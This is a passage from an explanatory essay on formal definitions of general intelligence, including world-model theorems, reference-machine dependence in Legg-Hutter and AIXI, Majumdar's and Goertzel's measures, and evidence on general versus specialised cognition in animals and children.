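Of these cases, only the goals "fail at this task" and "succeed at this task" are incoherent. Universal competence would also be incoherent if it meant success at anything a person can put into words. We can avoid this by counting something as a goal only if there is a definite fact about whether the agent has achieved it. Universal competence is then coherent, but no agent could have it. The mathematics doesn't support Bruiger's suspicion that the ideal is a contradiction in terms, because his argument depends on agents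 having something at stake.

### Many goals in one environment

A more reasonable standard compares an agent with the best that any agent could do, so that a goal no agent could achieve doesn't count against it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use such a standard in *General agents contain world models* and ask what an agent needs in order to meet it for many goals in a single environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, on the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine several simple goals in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault.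 The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

An agent qualifies if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. If the best possible chance is zero, any agent meets the requirement for that goal.

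Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out a *world model* from its choices. Here, that means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state. If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most about 2.4 points at depth 1,001. An agent that pursues longer goals, or succeeds more often, must therefore have learned more accurately how its environment works.

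The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70 percent of the time. One could ask an agent to pull it 100 times and to commit beforehand to the gate opening either more than 50 times or at most 50 times. A competent agent will choose "more than 50". If one repeats the question with higher numbers, it will switch to "at most" somewhere near 70, so one can infer the probability from the switch without looking inside the agent.

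The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no such model because the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that he was wrong about agents that can reliably pursue long goals of this sort. But a second theorem supports him when all of an agent's goals depend only on what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent can be perfect at its goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

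Real agents rarely meet the standard for every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested some that did not. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet the standard.

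The theorem proves that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent may do well without learning about very rare events. The proof assumes the agent can see its whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

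None of the earlier impossibility results rules out an agent like this, because the environment is finite, it contains no copy of the agent working against it, and someone states the goal, so the agent doesn't have to guess it. With an accurate model, an agent can in principle plan for any well-defined goal in that environment. The proof requires the agent to be good only at *n* fairly simple either-or goals, not at every goal up to depth *n*. Learning a modest set of tasks can therefore give an agent the knowledge it would need for tasks that nobody has set it, which is a limited form of competence at discretionary goals.

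An agent's range of competence is also limited by its model of the world. Richens and colleagues note that training an agent for a broad range of long tasks in the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world, and the world is open-ended and often unpredictable.

Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to show that adapting to some changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose that in a boiler room, high pressure and a red warning light always occur together. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can pursue any goal involving them, even if it doesn't know whether the pressure turns on the light or the light raises the pressure. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the agent needs to know which causes which.

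## Whether goals and environments can be weighted neutrally

If no system can succeed at every goal, a definition of general intelligence has to specify which successes count for more. Legg and Hutter's formula gives each environment the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so success in simple environments counts most. These weights depend on the programming language used, although the formula seems impartial because it doesn't mention humans or any particular task.

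### Changing the reference machine

In the earlier example with a specialist and a generalist, the three environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Suppose their complexities on another reference machine are 5, 6 and 1 bits.

| Environment | Old K and weight | New K and weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits, 0.25 | 5 bits, 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
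| Second | 4 bits, 0.0625 | 6 bits, 0.015625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 6 bits, 0.015625 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Old total** | | | about 0.016 | about 0.184 |
| **New total** | | | 0.5 | about 0.127 |

The generalist used to lead by almost twelve to one, and now the specialist leads by about four to one, although neither agent has changed. If the third environment is chess, a programming language with a one-symbol command for "set up a game of chess" could cause this reversal.

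The *invariance theorem* for Kolmogorov complexity does not prevent such reversals. Under the theorem, the complexity of any piece of data differs between two universal machines by at most a fixed number of bits, c. This is because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs, and c is roughly the length of the longer translator. In the example, the complexities changed by 3, 2 and 5 bits, so the theorem holds with c = 5.

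Because the weights are powers of two, five bits multiplied the third environment's weight by 32, though five bits make no practical difference to the size of a large compressed file. A translator of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes, could change a weight by a factor of up to about 10^301. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

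The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved that such reversals are always possible. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he explains that one can choose any environment and find a reference machine that makes every agent's score almost exactly half its value in that environment. One such machine gives the chosen environment a one-bit program and makes all other programs start with twenty zeros, so the other environments have a combined weight of less than one in a million. If the chosen environment is chess against a beginner, Deep Blue gets almost the highest possible score.

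### The dogmatic prior

The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. A predictor that starts with unsuitable weights makes some extra mistakes, but it sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so the evidence gradually corrects it. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves a similar result for learning from a set of examples, where the average extra error approaches zero as the set grows.

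An agent may never get this correction, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly this can affect AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. The paper is one of the most damaging criticisms of the universal intelligence measure, which Marcus Hutter helped to create.

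Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. A prior is an agent's set of initial beliefs, which for AIXI come from the reference machine. They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button". They then add an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the reward is zero forever, which they call hell.

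Suppose the prior assigns about 99 percent probability to this environment and about 1 percent to the ordinary mixture. Pressing the right button then has an expected value of at most about 0.01, even if it would actually earn the maximum reward of 1. If pressing left has an expected value of 0.2, AIXI will press left. It will not discover its mistake, because it would observe the same things under both possibilities as long as it keeps pressing left. It will try something else only if the expected value of pressing left falls almost to zero.

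An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior can do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which each correctly predicted digit earns a reward of 1. A policy that gets only every third digit right earns an average of one third per digit, while random guessing would earn one half. AIXI will still stick to the worse policy if its dogmatic prior is built around that policy.

The dogmatic prior is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Leike and Hutter use it to prove that an AIXI with one reference machine can score almost as low as possible when the examiner uses another. Very bad policies exist, since one can always turn a reward-maximising agent into a reward-minimising one. No computer can run the perfect minimiser, but a table of its first moves scores almost as low. If each reward is worth 95 percent of the one before, a table covering 100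 cycles leaves out only 0.6 percent of the total value. A computer can follow the table, so some dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it too.

An examiner can also keep AIXI the same and change the weights in the test. Whatever AIXI does first, some environment gives zero reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. With 99 percent of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For any policy that a computer can follow, there is also a universal machine whose weights give that policy almost the maximum score, and Leike and Hutter note that this includes doing nothing.

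### Comparing agents without weights

One way to avoid choosing weights is to ask only whether one agent dominates another. An agent that no other agent dominates is *Pareto optimal*. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to count in its favour whatever the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter show that no policy dominates another. Any two different policies must at some point act differently, say with one pressing left and its rival pressing right. A computable environment can lead both to that point, then give full reward forever for pressing left and nothing for pressing right. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the first policy.

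Together with Hibbard's result, this means that for any two agents that would ever act differently, the first scores higher on some reference machine and the second scores higher on another. *Realism about the external world* (2026) handles the same dependence on the choice of machine in a theory of prediction by keeping only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. If we did this with universal intelligence, we could not rank any agent above another.

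Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", although it may still serve as a gold standard. They attribute this subjectivity to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so its initial beliefs can determine what it ever learns.

Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that explores more. Its average results approach the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whatever the reference machine. But an agent can meet that standard by falling into an inescapable pit, where doing nothing is as good as any other action. BayesExp also has to try actions it considers very likely to be disastrous.

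### The search for a natural machine

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a reference machine with a hell environment built into it, and Leike and Hutter themselves call such machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already accepted in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents compare, and they suggested limiting its complexity, measured, for example, by its number of internal states and symbols.

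Defining a "natural" machine has proved hard. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a mathematical definition by considering random moves between universal machines, with a move more likely when the program that translates between the two machines is short. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a stable value, the machines visited most often could be called natural. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable distribution exists.

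Another proposal requires short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to pick the standard. The rule also might not exclude dogmatic machines. In the 99 percent example, running the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine and the policy, but it can also be short when the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

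Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice, because someone has to weight them. Young proved that such an average gives the same predictions as some single universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on without negotiating. That would make scores comparable, as the metre bar did for lengths, but the choice of machine would be a convention.

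*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* makes the problem a little easier by treating the choice of a reference machine as the choice of a code. The machine matters only because it determines which program each string of symbols stands for, and it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is.

Legg and Veness (2011) also provide some practical evidence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They built a test by drawing random programs from a very simple machine, which ran a language called BF. The test behaved sensibly, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. Legg and Veness found it somewhat encouraging that this was the first machine they had tried, but the evidence is thin because it was also the only one.

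Even if any single scale is arbitrary, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, some comparisons hold on every plausible machine, so the reply has some force. In any ordinary programming language, a game that rewards the player for repeating one action takes far fewer symbols to write than chess, so Legg and Hutter's ranking of a simple learner above Deep Blue probably holds for all such languages. However, somebody has to decide which machines are plausible.

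Even with an ideal machine, it would still be unclear why simplicity should matter so much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in Legg and Hutter's definition. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe. A doctor may rightly consider the simplest diagnosis first, but that doesn't make curing a simple disease a greater achievement.

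### Majumdar's four conditions

Majumdar concludes that nobody should call a system AGI without specifying four things:

- the family of tasks
- the distribution, or how likely each task is to come up
- the measure of performance
- the budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and tools

*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) illustrates what specifying the first of these involves. Its tasks are small worlds that combine rules from a stated set, and their difficulty depends on which rules, and how many, were absent from the system's training. Outside such artificial worlds, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out, nobody can list every task and environment, so a test always favours the ones its makers thought of.

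Given the four choices, a system must meet nine requirements to count as AGI in Majumdar's sense, including adapting to new tasks and accurately judging its own chances of success. The first requirement is breadth, which means the system must have a high probability, say at least 95 percent, of reaching a set level of performance on a task drawn at random from the distribution.

Majumdar then proves that a system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. The result follows almost immediately from the definition. Similarly, a driving examiner who chooses the route can decide the result of the test if there is one street where the learner always fails.

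Another theorem concerns small shifts in the distribution of tasks. If a system fails 3 percent of its tasks and the limit is 5 percent, replacing 1 percent of the distribution with a task it always fails raises its failure rate to just under 4 percent, so it still passes. Replacing 2.1 percent makes it fail. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can have this effect, but that is true only of a system already at the limit. The formal statement requires a shift larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5 percent here. Any test with a pass mark has this weakness, since one more wrong answer can fail a student who would otherwise have barely passed.

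The theorem against universal robustness has a more serious fault. Majumdar argues that a system isn't robust if a change to the tasks makes it do worse on any share of them, however small. But the definition of robustness allows some share of failures. If it allows 5 percent and the change harms performance on 1 percent of tasks, the system is still robust. The proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

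Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to nearly every question about what programs do. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner could in principle run an agent on every task and count its successes.

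Majumdar is right that claims of generality need a stated range of tasks, but most of the theorems add little to the definition. Some of Leike and Hutter's results are also easy once one sees the trick, such as using an environment that punishes AIXI's first move. The dogmatic prior is a deeper result because it shows that even an ideal learner may not overcome a bad starting point, however much experience it has.

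### Goertzel's open weights

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), Ben Goertzel proposed a measure with explicit weights, which he called *pragmatic general intelligence*. He wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialised.

It differs from Legg and Hutter's measure in separating goals from environments. The agent receives its goal as an input, so it doesn't have to work out from its rewards what someone wants. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

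Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is how well agent π is expected to achieve the goal over a period T. The factor τ is 1 if the period makes sense for the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For example, one second is too short a period for judging a soup. The sum covers all environments, goals and periods.

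Suppose a cook weights the kitchen at 0.7 and the garden at 0.3. In the kitchen, making soup has a weight of 0.9 and juggling eggs 0.1. In the garden, the only goal is mowing. Each goal has only one sensible time period. A household robot achieves 0.8 at soup, 0 at juggling and 0.5 at mowing, so it scores 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.654. A lawnmower that mows perfectly and does nothing else scores 0.3. If a gardener instead weights the kitchen at 0.2 and the garden at 0.8, the robot scores 0.544 and the lawnmower 0.8.

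The cook and the gardener rank the machines differently, just as the two reference machines ranked the specialist and the generalist differently. But here anyone can see that they disagree about how much the garden matters. Goertzel's formula lets people argue about the weights, though it doesn't make them neutral.

A second version, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides each achievement by the resources the agent used. Legg and Hutter give no credit for using fewer resources, but this version may give too much. An agent that achieves 0.5 with one unit of resources scores 0.5, while one that achieves 0.9 with ten units scores only 0.09, even though a patient who needs surgery might prefer the second agent.

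Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth*, which measures how evenly an agent's efficient achievement is spread over the weighted combinations of environment, goal and period. It uses entropy, a standard measure of spread. If an agent performs equally well in four equally weighted combinations, its breadth is 2 bits, whether its performance is good or bad. If it succeeds in only one, its breadth is 0. This meets the objection that a weighted total doesn't reward breadth itself, but the result depends on how the tasks are divided. A chess program has a breadth of 0 if chess counts as one task, and 3 bits if chess is split into eight equally weighted tasks, one per opening.

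All these totals make sense only if results from different tasks can be added together. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, warns that an average may be meaningless if the scores have no common scale. It isn't clear, for example, how to add a reaction time to a percentage of correctly translated sentences. He suggests setting an acceptable level of performance for each task and comparing tasks by how much computation it takes to find a method that reaches that level. Choosing those levels affects the result much as choosing weights does.

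### Weights from physics or from human life

One natural way to weight environments is by how common they are in the physical world. This would exclude imaginary worlds with hell built in, without referring to people. But "common" could mean filling the most space, lasting the longest or containing the most agents. Weighting by volume would favor almost empty space, which makes up nearly the whole universe and gives an agent very little to do.

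Physics is even less help in weighting goals than in weighting environments. It might supply ν, the weights of environments in Goertzel's formula, but nothing in physics makes boiling water more important than moving a pebble one centimetre to the left, so the weights of goals have to come from somewhere else. Goals could be weighted by simplicity, but measuring simplicity requires choosing a reference machine. They could be weighted by their contribution to survival, but that leaves out most discretionary goals. The remaining option is to weight them by what people or other creatures happen to want.

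In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposes an *embodied communication prior* for agents that have bodies and interact socially. He hopes to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality, and excessive anthropomorphism". Such weights could suit wolves or sociable robots as well as people, but they would be a poor guide to a solitary machine that proves theorems.

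Weights based on human concerns bring back a human standard, as Goldfeder and colleagues' restriction to useful tasks did. In both cases, the standard determines only which tasks count, so a machine could still score far above any human.

Such a scale would probably still give humans an advantage on many tasks. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles with structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. Human minds arose in human surroundings, so a test weighted towards those surroundings suits them. Most people would look incompetent on a test weighted towards a bat's tasks, such as catching insects in the dark by echolocation.

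## What animal and human cognition shows

Bats can catch insects in the dark because natural selection shaped their hearing for that job. Some evolutionary psychologists think the human mind consists largely of abilities like this, each of which evolved to solve one kind of problem. Such abilities are *domain-specific*, whereas a *domain-general* ability, such as learning by trial and error, helps with many kinds of problem. If all human abilities were domain-specific, people would be versatile only because they had many of them, and might have none that worked on a problem their ancestors never met.

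### The case against a general problem solver

In 1992 the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that there can be no general problem solver because there is no general problem. An animal has to eat, find a mate and avoid predators, and what counts as success differs for each. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, modern evolutionary psychology has its roots in the late 1980s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined Symons at the University of California.

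Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, imagine a woman who chooses a mate with the same taste preferences she uses to choose food. She would pick a very strange mate, because sweetness is a fair guide to ripe fruit but not to who would make a good father, and her way of choosing would soon die out.

They also argue that one lifetime is too short to learn some things. The children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease, but nobody could discover this from their own experience in time to choose a partner. Natural selection can build in an aversion to mating with siblings because it acts over many generations. Like Heylighen, they add that no animal has time to consider every possible course of action.

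These arguments count against a mind that starts with only a learning rule, but they don't show that an animal needs a separate way of thinking for each problem. A person can want food and a partner for unrelated reasons and use the same memory and planning ability to pursue both. Symons's point is also compatible with universal competence, since Legg and Hutter's formula scores each environment separately.

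Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can deal with new situations, an ability they call "improvisational intelligence". They think humans have this ability alongside a large collection of specialised mental programs. One of these programs works out what other people believe and want, and is normally triggered by people but not by rocks or buildings.

The boundaries between domains are also unclear. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* treats a domain as an adaptive problem, one whose solution helped an animal's ancestors survive or reproduce. A good memory for places helps an animal find water, return to food and avoid a predator's den, which could count as three domains or one. The paper tentatively suggests that several related pressures might together produce a fairly general mechanism. It also says there may often be no firm line between specific and general mechanisms.

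### When general learning pays

Built-in solutions work well in stable conditions, but they can fail when conditions change faster than natural selection can act. *The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* argues that evolution also produced general ways of learning, which let animals link events that their ancestors had no reason to connect. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned that the sound of a metronome meant food.

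In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed research on people and other animals and concluded that their minds probably combine general and specialised abilities. Inborn preferences can steer general learning towards what matters, as values do in Heylighen's account. For example, animals may learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers. Such preferences can also supply the separate standards of success that Cosmides and Tooby's argument requires, while a single learning process serves them all.

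Flexible behaviour seems to help animals in unfamiliar places. Burkart and colleagues report that bird species with larger brains and higher rates of innovation are more likely to establish themselves in new regions. Researchers have found similar links between brain size and colonisation in mammals, reptiles and amphibians.

Large brains are uncommon because they use a lot of energy and slow an animal's growth. An adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Slow growth is a disadvantage for a species whose members usually die young. The benefit of a large brain is also uncertain, since an animal that relies on learning may never learn what it needs. A specialised skill can require very little brain tissue. Hyenas handle social life about as well as the larger monkeys, but researchers have no evidence that they are especially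 clever at anything else.

### Generalist and specialist species

Species differ in how many ways of life they can follow. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, while raccoons eat fruit, crayfish, eggs and household rubbish. According to work by the biologist Matthew Forister and others, a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this work and infer that selection tends to favour organisms closely adapted to their local conditions.

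How strongly it does so depends on how much those conditions change. Suppose a specialist population grows by 80 percent in a wet year and halves in a dry one, while a generalist population grows by 10 percent every year. If every year is wet, the specialists grow much faster. If wet and dry years alternate, the specialist population is multiplied by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 every two years, and the generalist population by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. After 20 years, 1,000 specialists would become about 350, and 1,000 generalists about 6,700. The specialists decline even though their average yearly growth, 15 percent, is higher than the generalists'.

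Being a generalist in this sense doesn't require much intelligence, since even cockroaches are generalists. Burkart and colleagues make the related point that some animals adapt to the cold without any thought, by growing thicker fur in autumn.

Trade-offs between bodies also differ from trade-offs between skills. "A smart elephant makes a lousy bat," Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch remark in a reply to the review, but the elephant can't fly because of its weight. Learning to swim doesn't usually make a person worse at arithmetic, although it takes time that could be spent practising arithmetic. The biological evidence therefore supports specialisation where one design has to serve conflicting purposes, but it is less relevant to skills that can share the same brain.

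### A nutcracker's memory and a chimpanzee's

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow that lives in western North America, survives the winter by eating pine seeds it buried in autumn. One bird may bury 22,000 to 33,000 seeds, a few at a time, in thousands of places. In a laboratory study published in 1992, Russell Balda and Alan Kamil found that nutcrackers could still locate their buried seeds better than chance after 285 days.

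Balda, Kamil and two colleagues later compared nutcrackers with three species of jay. The nutcrackers did best at remembering positions but had no such advantage with colours. A bird with a better memory in general should have done better at both, so their memory for positions looks like a specialised ability. But Burkart and colleagues note that animals' abilities can carry over to other uses fully, partly or not at all.

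Another case is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa briefly showed him five numerals before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the right order. When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both succeeded about 80 percent of the time. At 210 milliseconds Ayumu still succeeded about 80 percent of the time, while the students fell to about 40 percent.

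But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and both matched Ayumu at the shortest exposure. This shows that the task isn't beyond human memory, though two people are too few to show how common the ability is. A list of tasks that people supposedly cannot do, such as Yampolskiy's, needs evidence from people who have seriously tried to learn them.

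Practice can also make a general ability look like a special one. A chess player or algebra student learns slowly at first, then recognises familiar patterns at once. Burkart and colleagues call such a skill a *secondary module*, because it has become as quick and automatic as an instinct. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Speed and ease therefore don't show that a skill is innate.

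Inflexible behavior is better evidence that an animal lacks general intelligence. A digging wasp measures the hole for its larva, which looks like careful planning, but if interrupted partway through, it has to start the whole sequence again.

### One factor in mice and monkeys

If general ability exists in other animals, individuals that do well on one kind of test should tend to do well on others, as people do. Mice show this pattern. Burkart and colleagues report that a single factor typically explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation in their scores on test batteries that include mazes, smells and learned fear, about the same share as in humans.

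The factor also predicts success at harder problems. Mice with high scores searched a complicated maze more efficiently and were better at working out what a new object meant by ruling out the alternatives. One team compared 43 mice on 21 other measures, such as running speed, balance and sensitivity to stress. General activity, physical ability and fear did not explain the factor, although mice that explored more tended to score higher.

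Evidence from apes is less consistent. A study of 99 chimpanzees found a general factor and estimated that genetic differences accounted for 53 percent of its variation. An earlier analysis of 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children found no general factor in either group. Human test batteries normally produce a general factor, so the negative result for the children suggests that the choice of tests or statistical method may have hidden it.

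Researchers can also compare whole species and ask whether some do better across the board. Burkart and colleagues describe several such comparisons:

| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory test | One factor correctly predicted 85 percent of species rankings |
| 62 primate species on reported innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extraction of hidden food | One factor explained 65 percent of the variation |
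| A later analysis of the same kinds of report | One factor explained almost 62 percent |
| 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks | No general factor |
| 23 individuals from four species of great ape on eight tasks | No general factor |

The factors in the first two comparisons correlate with each other and with brain size. Burkart and colleagues suspect that the last two comparisons failed because they used scores from individuals, which are noisier than species averages, and because the species were too similar in general ability. Small differences in habits could then obscure any general pattern. For example, *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* notes that wild chimpanzees use many kinds of tool to get food, whereas bonobos rely little on tools.

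### What a correlation leaves open

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the review with replies from other researchers, many of whom doubted that correlated scores reveal general intelligence. Franck Ramus extended Thomson's 1916 argument, saying that the correlations would appear even in a mind made entirely of specialised parts, because those parts depend on the same genes, nerve cells and nutrition. Arden and Zietsch made a similar point about harmful mutations, which tend to damage several abilities at once and so could make scores correlate even if the abilities are separate.

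Human evidence gives this objection some support. Ruben Arslan and colleagues noted that intelligence also correlates with health and height, and nobody thinks a single mental capacity makes people tall. They added that the review included no clear case of a species in which a well-designed search for a general factor had failed, which makes it hard to tell what a positive result means.

David Shuker and colleagues found that group size can bias comparisons based on reports from the wild. If researchers watch one troop of 60 monkeys and another of 20 for the same number of hours, the larger troop should produce about three times as many reports of new behaviour and of deception, even if all the monkeys are equally inventive. Species that live in large groups would then appear better at every ability measured this way.

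Robert Sternberg objected that the tests reflect human ideas of intelligence. He preferred to ask how well animals find food, build shelter and avoid predators. Burkart and colleagues replied that everyday tasks cannot distinguish flexible problem solving from a specialised adaptation, because a nutcracker that finds the seeds it has stored might be using either.

They accepted that correlations alone are insufficient. As a better test, they proposed teaching an animal to solve a problem in one domain and seeing whether it can apply the solution in another. Their review found no rodent or primate study that had tested whether animals with high general scores are better at this kind of transfer. The evidence for general learning in animals is fairly good, especially in mice, but the statistical factor measures general learning only indirectly.

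### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether humans differ from other apes only in having more general ability. If so, young children should outperform other apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from others, children should be ahead mainly on social tasks.

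The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not learned to read or started school. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and care centres. Each participant worked on 16 tasks for a total of three to five hours over several days.

In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a reward as it moved, choose the larger of two quantities, or work out from a noise where something was hidden. In the social tasks, they had to learn a solution by watching someone, follow another person's gaze, or work out what someone had tried and failed to do. These are the percentages of correct responses:

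| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Physical average** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **Social average** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

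The chimpanzees and children had equal averages on the physical tasks, but their scores on some of those tasks differed widely. Given one chance to use a stick to reach a reward, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23 percent of the children. The children were better at using a noise to find something hidden, scoring 85 percent to the chimpanzees' 61 percent. The children also scored highest on five of the six social tasks. On the sixth, gesturing to show the experimenter where a reward was, all three species scored between 72 and 74 percent.

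Learning by watching accounts for much of the social gap between the children and the chimpanzees. Without it, the children's social average would be about 69 percent and the chimpanzees' about 49, so the children would still lead by 20 points, down from 38.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results do not support the idea that humans differ only in having greater general ability. They also considered that humans may have a broader talent for reasoning about things they cannot see, since children did better at some tasks involving hidden physical causes, and other people's thoughts are hidden causes too.

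The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that this mattered, and that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects. The researchers also chose social tasks that matter for taking part in human culture, so the tests were not a neutral sample of social skills.

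The children's age is a more serious limit. They were two years old, with years of brain growth ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. The experiment shows that two-year-olds lack a uniform lead over apes, but it cannot show whether adults' lead comes from culture, later brain growth or both.

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists ten more primate species and four parrot species that have since taken all or part of the battery. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, whose brains are far smaller. These findings fit badly with a general ability that rises steadily with brain size. But the battery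 may be too easy or too coarse to detect differences that matter in the wild.

Researchers still combine the tasks into a single score. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a 2025 study, averages chimpanzees' results on 13 tasks from the battery. This may be reasonable for comparing chimpanzees with one another. But in Herrmann and colleagues' data, averaging the physical and social scores would give children 71 percent and chimpanzees 52 percent, which would look like a general advantage for children even though the entire difference comes from the social scores.

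### Learning from other people

Herrmann and colleagues think that early social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thought. Children learn a language from the people around them, then practical skills, and in many societies writing and mathematics. A child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Seed and Tomasello (2010) also link uniquely human skills to a cultural way of life, built on an understanding of objects and space that all primates share.

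Learning from others may also explain how general ability could evolve even though it requires extra brain tissue. That tissue is more likely to produce useful skills in a young ape that can watch its mother open a nut than in one that has to discover everything alone. Burkart and colleagues therefore expect that species with more chances to learn from others will also evolve better general learning.

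Orangutans provide a small test of this idea. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live under similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the prediction, but two species can differ for many other reasons. Octopuses are a difficult case for the theory, since most live short, solitary lives and still solve new problems.

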